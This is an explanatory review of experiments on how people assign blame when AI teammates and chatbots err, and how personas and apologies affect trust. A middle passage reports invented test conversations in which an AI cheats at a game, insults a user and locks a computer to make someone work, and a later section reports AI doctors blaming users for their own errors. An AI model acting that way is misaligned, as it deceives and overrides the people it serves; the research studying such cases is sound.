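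### Taking responsibility for an AI teammate

The largest experiments on self-blame are about people who work alongside an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by Greg Nyilasy and colleagues, reports four scenario experiments with 1,801 participants in total. In each scenario, a team of two at a bank or other lender makes a harmful mistake, and nobody knows which member caused it. Participants held a human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when both were human.

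In the first experiment, 302 people imagined checking loan applications, half with an AI system as their teammate and half with a colleague. The lender then received complaints about discrimination, and an internal audit found the team responsible. Participants rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible").

The later experiments used similar stories and three sliders that divided responsibility between the teammates, with 50 meaning an equal split. Participants judged themselves in some versions and an employee in the story in others. The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

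| Experiment | Participants | Human being judged | The team's mistake | Responsibility when paired with an AI | Responsibility when paired with a human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 | "Employee 1" | Falsified clients' finances | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (same) | "Employee 1" | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
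| 3 | 296 | The participant | Loans that clients could not repay | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 | "Jo" | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | (same) | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect appeared in every comparison. In the second experiment, it was not detectably larger for falsifying clients' finances than for a filing error that only made another team work overtime.

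Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the effect outweighs the self-serving bias. The fourth experiment, the only one to compare self-judgements directly with judgements of someone else, suggests that the two are about equally strong. Participants rated themselves less responsible than Jo, by 8 points when the teammate was an AI and by 10 when it was a human. But they did not use the AI as a scapegoat, and rated themselves about 10 points more responsible with an AI teammate than with a human one. As a result, participants with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 56, almost the same as the 55 that others gave Jo with a human teammate.

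People also disagreed a lot about how to divide responsibility between a human and an AI. When both teammates were human, most people judging the falsified finances stayed near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 11 points. They had no way to tell Employee 1 from Employee 2. When one teammate was an AI, the standard deviation was 23 points around an average of 65, so a sizeable minority probably held the AI more responsible than the human.

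### Why the human gets more of the responsibility

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, which Carro and Lagnado also used to interpret their bank-hacking results. On this account, people see the AI as carrying out orders and the human as free to question its output, override it or pass the problem to someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues compare the AI to the mechanics in Volkswagen's emissions scandal, whom people held less accountable than the executives who had pressured them.

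To test this, participants in the second experiment also rated which teammate had more autonomy, again on a scale where 50 meant no difference. The human scored 70 to 72 when paired with an AI and 53 to 54 when paired with another human. An AI teammate raised the human's responsibility rating by 12.2 points, and a statistical analysis estimated that perceived autonomy could account for 5.3 of them. More than half of the effect therefore has some other explanation.

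Even the 5.3 points are uncertain, because participants answered the questions about autonomy after those about responsibility, on the same kind of slider. Someone who had just held the human responsible might have rated the human as more autonomous to be consistent. None of the four experiments varied how much freedom the AI had. A better test would be to tell some participants that the AI could only make recommendations and others that it could approve loans by itself.

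Nyilasy and colleagues also tested rival explanations, including that participants took the blame because they thought a team with an AI performed better or worse, or because they wanted to look good. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ in their ratings of the team or their scores on a test of social desirability, and the effect remained after controlling for both.

The third experiment tested whether working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, which they might try to restore by taking responsibility for mistakes. Participants with an AI teammate did not feel significantly more threatened than the others. Those who felt threatened took less responsibility, so the threat could not explain why participants with an AI teammate took more.

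The last rival explanation was mind perception, the degree to which people see an entity as able to plan and act or to feel. In the fourth experiment, participants rated their teammate's ability to tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They gave the AI about 3.6 out of 7 and the human between 4.6 and 5.0. These ratings did not predict how participants divided responsibility, which counts against the idea that people excuse an AI simply because they see it as having less of a mind. The experiment is a weaker test of Malle and colleagues' condition that a target of blame must understand norms, because only one of the four abilities was about right and wrong, and the analysis averaged all four ratings.

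Many people would expect an employee who works with an AI to check its decisions, much as lecturers expect students to check references. This expectation could also explain, more simply, why participants gave the human more than half of the responsibility, and the experiments did not rule it out. In the Path Model, the expectation is an obligation, so participants who held it had a good reason to assign responsibility this way. Nyilasy and colleagues think participants had no good reason to prefer either teammate and should have split responsibility equally.

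The sliders also left out the bank and the company that built the AI. Because the later sliders divided a fixed total between the two teammates, a participant who thought it made no sense to blame software could assign responsibility only to the human. If the companies had been options, some of that responsibility might have gone to one of them, as survey respondents named companies far more often than the user. The experiments therefore show that people give a human more responsibility relative to an AI than relative to another human, but not that people feel guiltier after working with an AI.

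Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, so readers cannot check whether the researchers chose their analyses before seeing the data. But all four experiments found the same effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A larger uncertainty is that participants only imagined a mistake, and they might not react the same way to a real one that could get them fired. If they would, staff who work with AI may accept blame for errors they could not have caught. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that employers make clear who may override the AI and keep records of its recommendations.

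### Failures that come to light late

Participants in the loan audit learned that their team had made a mistake, but not which decision had caused it. Finding the cause is harder for people who use several AI systems in turn, since a bad result may appear only after many decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*.

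The player commanded five aircraft and could send them to defend an aircraft carrier or to attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser suggested how many aircraft to use for defence, and another suggested how many to use for attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. A running score was visible, but it did not show which earlier decisions had helped or hurt. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

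Neither adviser gave the best possible advice. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft together as soon as the enemy arrived, whereas players scored higher when they sent them late and gradually. The timing of attacks affected scores much less. Yet after a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late. This switch was much less common after a good game.

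Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which decisions had caused the failure and tended to attribute it to one of the AI agents. The first claim is plausible, because players often changed something that had little effect on their score. The evidence doesn't establish the second, because the analysis relies on players' moves and scores, not on asking them whom they blamed. The AI agents only made suggestions, so a player who changed the timing of attacks may have been correcting their own decision.

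Parakh and Feigh also offer an explanation in which players did not blame the attack adviser. Players may have thought they had lost because their defence was too weak, and held back attacking aircraft as a reserve. In that case they correctly identified the problem but chose a poor remedy. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask players after each game which adviser, if either, they blamed.

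The later a user learns of an error, the harder it is to identify the cause. A student who used one chatbot to find sources and another to rewrite the essay may not hear about a false reference until weeks later. By then the student may not remember which chatbot produced it, and may stop using the wrong one.

### Choosing a chatbot or having no choice

None of the experiments described so far used an ordinary chatbot. The participants dealt with a robot, a computer, a navigation app or a loan system that existed only in a story. The naval advisers sent suggestions through a chat window, but they were programs trained to play the game and could not hold a conversation.

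The closest evidence comes from customer service. In *When AI-chatbots disappoint*, Castillo, Canhoto and Said (2024) studied how customers assign responsibility when a company's chatbot fails them. They began with 39 interviews. In a doctoral thesis on the same project, Castillo (2022) divides the situations customers described into three kinds. Some customers used the chatbot voluntarily, some felt forced to use it because they could find no other way to contact the company, and others felt deceived because they had thought they were dealing with a person.

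The researchers then compared voluntary and forced use in two experiments, with 315 and 324 participants in the United States. Participants talked to a chatbot that the researchers had programmed. Half had no alternative, while the other half seemed to have a choice between the chatbot and another way of contacting the company. When the service failed, those without a choice held the company more responsible.

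Castillo, Canhoto and Said (2021), in *Forced chatbot interactions*, describe the judgement in terms close to Weiner's dimensions. Customers who had no choice about using the chatbot attributed the failure more to the company and thought the company more able to have prevented it. They also thought the cause was more lasting, so they would expect the chatbot to fail again. These judgements were stronger when the technology had failed than when another part of the service process had. They also varied with the severity of the failure.

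Part of the effect came from disappointment. Customers without a choice found that the service fell further short of their expectations, and those who were more disappointed held the company more responsible. The researchers suggest that having no choice makes customers more mentally involved, which raises their expectations. Alternatively, the lack of choice may have annoyed customers, leading them to rate everything about the experience more harshly.

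The experiments found that customers held the company less responsible for a chatbot's failure when they had chosen to use the chatbot. They do not show whether those customers blamed themselves, the chatbot or nobody instead. Inside Retail reports that in the same researchers' earlier interviews with 27 chatbot customers, people blamed the company rather than themselves for failed conversations.

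Older marketing research gives some reason to think that choice affects self-blame. In *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production*, Bendapudi and Leone studied customers who help produce a service that involves no AI. They found signs of the self-serving bias in how satisfied these customers were with the company, and the bias was weaker when customers could choose whether to take part. A customer who chose the chatbot over the telephone contributed to the failure through that choice, and may find it harder to blame only the company.

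### Employees, customers and the student

The service experiments seem to conflict with the loan experiments. Pavone, Meyer-Waarden and Munzel (2023) compared service failures by a chatbot and by a human agent, and found that customers blamed the company more when the chatbot failed, because they saw the chatbot as lacking intention and control. Participants in the loan experiments also saw the AI as having little control, but this belief was associated with holding the human teammate more responsible.

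The results probably differ because of who else was involved. An employee who approves loans has a duty to get them right, and the scale in the loan experiments did not include a company, whereas a customer asking about a refund has no duty to know the policy and would naturally complain to the company. People seem to shift responsibility from the AI to whoever they think was in charge of it, who may not be the user.

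People who only receive a decision, such as rejected loan applicants, rarely need to blame themselves for it. Across eleven studies, *Thumbs Up or Down* found that consumers could easily attribute an unfavourable decision to something outside themselves, whether an algorithm or a person had made it. A bank employee who worked with the AI is not merely a recipient of the decision.

The student with the false reference is more like the employee. The student chose the chatbot, wrote the prompt and submitted the essay, and could have checked the reference first. Based on the experiments, we would expect self-blame under these conditions. But a failed essay is more serious than a lost treasure hunt, so the student may be more prone to the self-serving bias and blame the chatbot.

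Telling the office workers whom Khurana and colleagues observed that the chatbot was wrong would probably have stopped them from blaming themselves. It would help the student or the bank employee much less, because they already know that something went wrong and think they should have caught it.

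## How a humanlike persona changes who is blamed

A company can offer the same model as a plain text box or as an assistant with a name, a face and a favourite film. The model will make the same mistakes either way, but users may judge them differently. Researchers have made two main predictions about the difference.

One prediction is that a persona shifts blame from the developer or deployer to the chatbot. A chatbot that has a personality and talks about its intentions may seem to act deliberately and to understand norms, both of which matter in the Path Model. The other prediction is that a persona softens the user's reaction to the error. People expect humans to make mistakes, so an error by a humanlike chatbot may seem too ordinary to need explaining.

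The company would benefit in both cases. Some marketing researchers think the company would suffer instead, because customers expect more of a humanlike chatbot and may be angrier when it fails.

### Seeing a mind in an AI

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and the humans involved less. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as an AI labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They rated how far the AI could plan and make intentional decisions (agency) and how far it had emotions and a personality (experience). They also divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

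The AI received 8% of the blame on average, compared with 40% for the programmer, 35% for the company and 17% for the government. But people who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share. For each extra point on the seven-point scale of mind perception, the AI's share rose by about four percentage points and the company's fell by about three. The programmer's and the government's shares did not clearly change. Experience predicted the AI's share more strongly than agency did, although participants rated the AIs very low on experience.

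This study cannot show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the blame, so in a second study Joo varied how the stories described the AI. The 163 participants read about an AI that gave important people priority for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Half read about an ordinary program, and the rest read about a character such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7.

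In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Participants again divided 100% of the blame, but this time the story described what the company, the programmer and a team managing the AI had each done.

| Party | Study 2, plain AI (1–7) | Study 2, humanlike AI (1–7) | Study 3, plain AI (share) | Study 3, humanlike AI (share) |
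|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6% | 10% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29% | 23% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11% | 11% |
| Team managing the AI | – | – | 31% | 30% |

People blamed the humanlike AI more in both experiments. They blamed the company less only in the third study, where participants divided a fixed amount of blame among the parties. When participants could rate each party separately, the company's rating rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. Joo warns that the results depend on how researchers measure blame, a problem that also complicated the comparison of the bank-hacking experiments.

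The company's smaller share of blame in the third study is also weaker evidence than it looks. Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in one direction only, and the result was barely significant (p = .045). A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .09, above the usual threshold of .05. A one-tailed test makes sense when the researcher has predicted the direction of a particular difference, but Joo predicted only that some human party would receive less blame, without saying which.

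Even with Tony in the story, the company received more than twice the AI's share of the blame. Joo therefore presents the results as an early sign that scapegoating is possible. Joo suggests that the company, but not the programmer, might benefit because companies are complex and opaque, while a programmer's part in building an AI is specific and hard to deny. None of the studies tested this explanation.

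Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and none of the AIs in the published examples was giving someone a wrong answer in conversation. Other research casts doubt on how much mind perception matters. It did not explain the results of the loan experiments, and its link with fault was weak among the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

### Whether the company gets less of the blame

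Two later projects tested whether the same shift occurs with AI systems closer to today's chatbots. In *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, Mello and colleagues asked 430 people to read six descriptions of a home assistant doing good and bad things. The assistant was highly humanlike, slightly humanlike or not humanlike at all. As in Joo's studies, participants blamed the AI more when it was more humanlike. Those who gave the AI more responsibility also gave the company less, with a strong correlation (r = −0.68).

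Mello and colleagues call this responsibility displacement. However, the correlation is based on differences between people. Some people may generally think of AI systems as independent while others think of them as products, and these groups would give opposite answers whatever the assistant was like. To show that a persona protects a company, researchers would have to find that people blame the company less when they read about the humanlike version of the assistant than the plain one.

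Petersen and Almor (2025) made that comparison in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, changing only the grammar of the story. In both versions, a language model called "Dr. A.I." recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" and acted on what it "knew" about users. In the other, the company designed Dr. A.I. as a tool, and the tool generated the recommendation. The 122 participants, all students, rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

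The students held the company most responsible (71 on average), followed by the AI (49) and the patients (42). The active wording led students with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible, but had no such effect on students with more experience. Petersen and Almor think experience makes people less susceptible to the wording because they already have some idea of how the technology works and don't need to infer it from the sentence.

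Petersen and Almor also report that the active wording reduced the company's responsibility, but this result is hard to interpret. The company's average rating was slightly higher with the active wording (72) than with the passive one (69), and the reduction appears only in a statistical model that accounts for experience. In that model, the reduction was stronger among experienced students, who did not blame the AI more. If blame had moved from the company to the AI, both changes should have appeared in the same people.

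Companies often describe their own models in this way. Petersen and Almor quote OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", Microsoft's that Copilot "promises to unlock productivity for everyone", and Google's that Gemini "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". OpenAI acknowledges errors but presents ChatGPT as the one making them. With the company as the subject, the sentence might be "We have released a model that sometimes produces false answers". This experiment suggests that the choice of subject would matter most to readers who know little about AI, and that it would affect their view of the model more clearly than their view of the company.

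### When an error seems normal

Participants in all of these studies answered a direct question about who was responsible, but a user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never consider that question. Weiner observed that people look for causes mainly when an outcome is both bad and unexpected, so anything that makes an error less surprising should also make users less curious about its cause.

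Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, apply this reasoning to chatbots. People know that humans make mistakes, so a minor error should seem more normal from a chatbot that seems human, making users less inclined to look for the cause and less dissatisfied with the service. Two experiments generally supported the theory. The more human the chatbot seemed, the more normal the situation felt after an error, the less users tried to explain the error, and the less it harmed their satisfaction.

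This may be compatible with Joo's finding that people blame a humanlike AI more. A persona could make users less likely to wonder who is at fault, but more likely to blame the chatbot if asked. The errors also differed in seriousness. A minor misunderstanding about an order is easy to forgive, but people are unlikely to dismiss the violent videos in Joo's third study as a slip anyone might make.

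Brendel and colleagues conclude that humanlike design matters most for chatbots that are more likely to make errors, such as those based on language models. This is sensible advice for a company that wants satisfied customers, but it could be bad for the customers, because someone who excuses an error does not find out whether its cause is lasting. A student who thinks "anyone can mix up a reference" has treated a common weakness of language models as a momentary lapse, and may not check the next reference. Explaining an error matters most for calibrated trust when the error will happen again.

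### Angry customers

A humanlike persona can also hurt the company. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) argue that customers expect a humanlike chatbot to be more capable, and that angry customers punish the company when the chatbot falls short. Despite the title, the researchers measured satisfaction, opinions of the company and willingness to buy, but not blame.

The researchers first analysed 461,689 conversations between customers of a mobile phone company and its chatbot, a cartoon young woman with a name and a page listing her likes and dislikes. Every customer saw the same character, so the researchers used how often customers addressed her by name as a measure of how much they treated her as human. About 7.5% of the conversations ended with a rating. Customers who used the name more were less satisfied if their messages contained angry words, but using the name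 made no clear difference among customers who showed no anger. Use of the name is a rough measure because an angry customer may use it sarcastically. Some of the anger also arose during the conversation.

Four experiments gave the researchers more control. In one, participants imagined that a new camera had arrived broken shortly before a trip. To make half of them angry, the researchers added a late delivery and a long, useless call to customer service to the story. The participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and said "I". Both chatbots gave the same help and ended by promising that a staff member would be in touch.

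Angry participants gave Jamie 2.1 stars out of five and the automated centre 2.6. Calm participants rated Jamie slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a story meant to make people sad, participants gave Jamie 2.5 stars and the automated centre 1.9. So a bad mood alone doesn't turn people against a humanlike chatbot. Crolic and colleagues explain that anger, unlike sadness, makes people inclined to hold others responsible and to retaliate.

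In another experiment, participants expected Jamie to do more for them (5.5 out of 7) than the automated centre (4.9), but afterwards rated the two about equally. Angry participants were less willing to buy from the company after talking to Jamie. The researchers think disappointment explains this, although they found no clear difference between angry and calm participants in how strongly expectations affected willingness to buy.

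The last experiment provides better evidence because it changed expectations directly. Some participants read a warning that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they should not get their hopes too high. They then expected no more of Jamie than of the automated centre, and Jamie no longer hurt angry customers' opinion of the company. Jamie also did no harm when it solved the customer's problem.

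These results count against the idea that a persona shields the company, at least with angry customers. They rated the company lower too, even though they had Jamie to blame. They may not have blamed the company for the failure, just as a diner may avoid a restaurant after one rude waiter without thinking the owner did anything wrong, but a lost sale harms the business either way.

Crolic and colleagues' findings also seem to conflict with the claim that people forgive a humanlike chatbot's errors. They could both hold if customers expect a humanlike chatbot to be more useful overall but to make occasional mistakes. Customers would then forgive a small mistake on the way to a solution but resent a friendly assistant that solves nothing. The starting mood also differs, because Crolic and colleagues' customers were angry before the chatbot wrote anything. No experiment has yet varied both the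 customer's anger and the seriousness of the chatbot's error to see which matters more.

Mercieca and Castillo (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI fails?*, link expectations more directly to blame. They propose that humanlike features lead customers to expect responsibility and accountability as well as competence, so a failure may provoke stronger emotions and reactions. If that is right, a humanlike chatbot that apologises and then does nothing may be especially provoking, because the apology implies a responsibility that the chatbot cannot carry out. How well the apology matches the persona also matters for restoring trust.

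### Blaming the person in the conversation

The persona experiments mostly compare blame for the AI with blame for the organisations behind it. In interviews, people also blame the user. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people without expert knowledge of AI and showed them seven invented conversations in ChatGPT's interface. In each, the AI did something wrong, such as insulting a user who had asked for encouragement, appearing to cheat at a coin-tossing game, or locking someone's computer to make them work.

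For every conversation, some participants blamed the human user. They thought the user should have known what an AI can and cannot do, or should have stopped. One found it strange to keep arguing with "something that can think faster than you can". Participants who knew more about chatbots often blamed poor prompting. Others blamed the programmer, reasoning that whatever an AI does must come from whoever made it.

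One participant in Banks's study attributed motives to a dishonest AI ("It's looking out for its best interests") but blamed a human for them, calling this "a problem with the programmer". If many people think this way, a humanlike persona could make users talk about a chatbot as though it had a mind without changing whom they hold responsible. This is only one participant's view, however, and Banks did not count how many people blamed each party.

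The conversation most like the student's false reference was about a holiday in Hawaii. The AI recommended a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-coloured sand and a rare flying dog. Fifteen of the 28 participants called this bad behaviour, four called it good, and nine had mixed or unclear views, some because they found it funny and thought the user could tell it was false. Participants who objected described the claims as untrue more often than as lies. The AI was excited and friendly throughout, so a lively persona alone did not persuade most participants that it meant to deceive. More believable falsehoods might have produced a different result.

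Participants faulted users and programmers least when the AI told someone to write a paper without logic because "logical consistency is a prison". Many thought the system had broken down or that someone had hacked it. They seem to have blamed the AI because it was obviously malfunctioning, not because of any humanlike quality. Banks gave all the conversations the same interface and did not compare personas, so the interviews cannot show how a name or a face affects blame.

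### Which parts of a persona matter

A persona has many parts, and researchers usually change several at once. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish humanlike design, which the company controls, from anthropomorphism, which is how people interpret that design. Even if a company removes a chatbot's face and name, its fluent language may still give users the impression of a mind. The researchers compare this to seeing faces in clouds, and note that knowing the other party is a computer may not prevent it.

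Joo's Tay had a name, sex, age, height, pet and hobbies. Tony was also said to be able to make intentional decisions, which describes the AI's abilities more than its style. Under the Path Model, that claim alone should increase blame, even for an AI without a name. The table gives the most relevant comparison for each feature.

| Feature | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name and first-person speech | Crolic and colleagues added both together | No clear effect on angry customers' opinion of the company |
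| Face | Crolic and colleagues added one to the chatbot that already had a name and said "I" | A slightly lower opinion, but possibly by chance |
| Expressed feeling | Mello and colleagues varied how humanlike a chatbot's language was | More trust, because it seemed more attuned to users' emotions; this experiment was about trust, not blame |
| Claimed expertise | Shi and colleagues showed people a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor | Most held the company responsible, but there was no comparison without the claim |
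| Communicating in words | Longin and colleagues compared this with communicating through touch | No difference in responsibility |
| Active wording in descriptions | Petersen and Almor changed the grammar | More responsibility for the AI among people with little AI experience |

Only the last two rows describe tests of how a single feature affects responsibility. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people held even basic AI assistants partly responsible alongside their users, while still seeing the assistants as tools. If people hold an assistant that communicates only through touch as responsible as one that uses words, they don't need to converse with a machine to blame it.

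Crolic and colleagues came closest to testing the effects of a name and a face separately. When the chatbot left the problem unresolved, angry customers rated the company 5.1 out of 7 if the chatbot was plain, 4.7 if it had a name and said "I", and 4.3 if it also had a face. Only the difference between the first and last ratings was statistically reliable. The decline suggests that the effects of humanlike features add up, but it does not establish whether the face had any effect of its own.

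Physical appearance may matter more for robots than for chatbots. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment by Hinds and co-authors in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. A robot's body is much harder to ignore than a small picture beside a chatbot's text, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

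The most important gap in the research is how expressed feeling affects blame. In Joo's first study, perceived experience predicted blame for the AI more strongly than perceived agency did, which suggests that a chatbot that talks about its emotions would draw more blame than one that talks about its plans. But expressing feeling can also seem like a fault in itself. Some of Banks's interviewees objected that the AI offered emotional advice without knowing what a bad day feels like. To separate these effects, researchers could have a chatbot make the same error with and without expressing regret, then ask users how much they blame the chatbot and the company.

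Claimed expertise may have the opposite effect to the other features, since most of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed about the false counsellor held the company responsible. Claiming a licence creates an obligation that offering a plain text box does not. If the student's chatbot had introduced itself as a university librarian, the student would have had more reason to complain about whoever gave it that role.

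### A scapegoat or someone to challenge

Mello and colleagues argue that companies have a perverse incentive to make AI humanlike, because users then trust it more and hold the company less accountable. The evidence for the effect on trust is stronger. In their experiment with 309 people who talked to a chatbot, more humanlike language increased trust on every measure, including behaviour. The evidence that companies are blamed less consists mainly of the percentages of blame divided among parties in Joo's work and a correlation between two ratings. The extra trust would be harmful on its own, since users who trust a chatbot more are likely to check it less.

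Organisations can also use an AI without a persona as an excuse. Joo describes how, in 2020, Stanford Medical Center's list of people due to receive the first COVID-19 vaccines included only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians, but also some administrators and people working from home. The hospital's leaders apologised and pointed to a "very complex" algorithm. Some of the doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", even though the program that produced the list had no name or face. The excuse depended on the system being complicated and hidden, and a persona would have added little to it.

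A defender of personas could reply that they give users someone to challenge. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes a philosophical tradition, going back to P. F. Strawson, in which blame expresses a demand on the person blamed. Users may find it easier to demand something of a character than of a program without a persona, and a chatbot that receives a complaint can sometimes correct its answer at once. Killoran and Park's argument that blaming an AI can reveal what went wrong also supports this view, if someone at the company reads the complaints.

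But people already challenge chatbots that have hardly any persona, as Erdal's ChatGPT users did. A character also cannot pay a refund or decide to retrain the model. Stedtler and Leventi cite the philosopher Tollon, who argues that people can take an objective attitude to AI systems, treating them as things rather than as someone to resent, and still hold someone responsible. If Tollon is right, users do not need a persona to hold someone accountable.

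A persona may also harm people uninvolved in the error. Stedtler and Leventi warn that when companies give assistants a gender, users may judge the assistants' mistakes by stereotypes and then judge humans the same way. Journalists have called Amazon's Alexa, which has a female voice, "hysterical" when it malfunctioned. In an experiment by Mahmood and Huang, men preferred an apologetic assistant with a female voice to one with a male voice, and interrupted assistants more often than women did.

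The reply would be more convincing if users who challenged the chatbot reliably reached the company. In Crolic and colleagues' study, angry customers rated the company lower after talking to the chatbot Jamie, even though it had told them that a member of staff would contact them. A company could also put its own name beside the persona's. If a visible name attracts blame, as BBC and Ipsos suggested for news outlets, users could keep a friendly assistant and still see who is responsible for its mistakes.

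## Experiments on restoring trust after an error

A company can decide how its chatbot responds when a user points out a mistake, just as it can give the chatbot a name and a face. Researchers call such responses trust repair, which Esterwood and Robert (2021) define as what the trusted party does to restore trust after a real or perceived failure. The table shows how six kinds of repair might look after a chatbot has given a student a false reference.

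| Kind of repair | Example | What it could tell the student about the next reference |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I gave you a false reference." | Very little |
| Explanation | "I wrote the reference without looking it up." | Whether the cause will last, if the explanation is true |
| Denial | "The article exists. The catalogue must be incomplete." | That it is probably sound, if the denial is true |
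| Promise | "I'll check every reference from now on." | That errors will become rarer, if the promise holds |
| Correction | "That article doesn't exist. Here is one that does." | That the chatbot can sometimes find a right answer after a wrong one |
| Demonstrated improvement | The next fifty references all turn out to be real | That errors have probably become rarer |

Most real responses combine several of these. Harland and colleagues list twelve components of an apology, including accepting responsibility, expressing regret and offering repair. In their example, a café server looks at a phone and spills coffee on a customer's book. The server can promise to put the phone away and offer to replace the book, but must then do both, which is a separate component called demonstration.

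Much of the evidence comes from studies of robots. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which people worked with a robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one. The robot then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or gave an explanation ("I see that was the wrong serial number"). The explanation helped people's opinion of the robot's integrity more than the other responses did, whether or not the robot looked human. However, the explanation identified the mistake without giving a cause, so participants may have been responding to the robot's admission of error.

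Expressing regret also seems to help restore trust. *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021) compared messages that contained an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the message expressed regret, and it recovered more when the message also included an explanation. Denial is riskier, since a robot's denial in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

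### Taking the blame or blaming something else

An apology can attribute an error to the chatbot (an internal attribution) or to another cause (an external attribution). An apology with an external attribution still expresses regret, unlike a denial.

In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) tested whether the best way for an AI agent to apologize depends on how human it seems. In their experiment, 193 people played a stock market game with advice from either a humanlike or a machine-like AI agent. The game had five rounds of eight investment choices, so the researchers could follow trust as it grew, fell after a failure and recovered after an apology. The apology blamed either the agent or something outside it, which gave four groups of about 48 people.

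Kim and Song found that trust in the humanlike agent recovered better when it took the blame, while trust in the machine-like agent recovered better when it blamed something else. They started from two theories that seem to compete. If people treat computers as social actors, they should respond well when an agent admits fault, as they would with a person. But people also tend to expect machines to be accurate (automation bias), and an internal fault contradicts that expectation while an external cause does not. The results suggest that the first theory holds for humanlike agents and the second for machine-like ones.

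*I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (Kim and Song, 2023) describes a second experiment with the same kind of game. It compared people who thought AI could improve with people who thought its abilities were fixed. The 150 participants lost less trust when they believed AI could improve, and also when the apology gave an external cause for the error. Trust recovered most among those who saw AI as fixed and were given an external cause. That makes sense, because a fault inside an AI that cannot change is permanent. But people who saw AI as fixed had also lost more trust, so they had more to regain.

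A larger experiment seems to contradict the pattern for humanlike agents. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) showed 512 people in China a conversation in which an AI doctor gave dubious advice about fish oil. The doctor then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for providing too little. It appeared either as a humanlike character or as an ordinary ChatGPT window. The table gives average trust after the attempted repair, on a scale from 1 to 7.

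| Version of the doctor | Took the blame | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike character | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT window | 3.96 | 3.49 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that external attribution works better for humanlike doctors and internal attribution for plain ones. This is the opposite of Kim and Song's result, which they wrongly cite as showing that external attribution works better for a humanlike agent. But the difference for the humanlike doctor is only 0.05 points, far too small to support a conclusion. The experiment does show that people trusted a plain chatbot less when it blamed the user.

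The doctor's tone mattered too. Some participants received a warm, sympathetic message and others a factual one with advice on dosage. Among the eight groups, average trust was highest (4.38) for a warm, humanlike doctor that blamed the user, but the difference from the same doctor taking the blame (4.13) could easily be chance. Trust was lowest (3.36) for a plain, factual chatbot that blamed the user. A friendly persona may therefore let a company blame its users without losing their trust, even when the users did nothing wrong.

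### Why the robot studies disagree

Studies of robots also disagree on whether accepting blame or shifting it does more for trust. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed external factors and worst when it attributed the failure to a lack of integrity. *Who's Sorry Now* cites an experiment by Correia and co-authors in which a robot that accepted the fault ("There was a failure in my speech module") kept people's trust better than one that shifted the blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), 37 people likewise thought AI agents were more intelligent and likeable when they accepted the blame and apologised sincerely.

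The findings conflict partly because "external" can mean different things. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it meant blaming the user, which may seem rude as well as evasive. In a stock market game, an outside cause is easier to believe, and so less likely to sound like an excuse, because markets do move unexpectedly.

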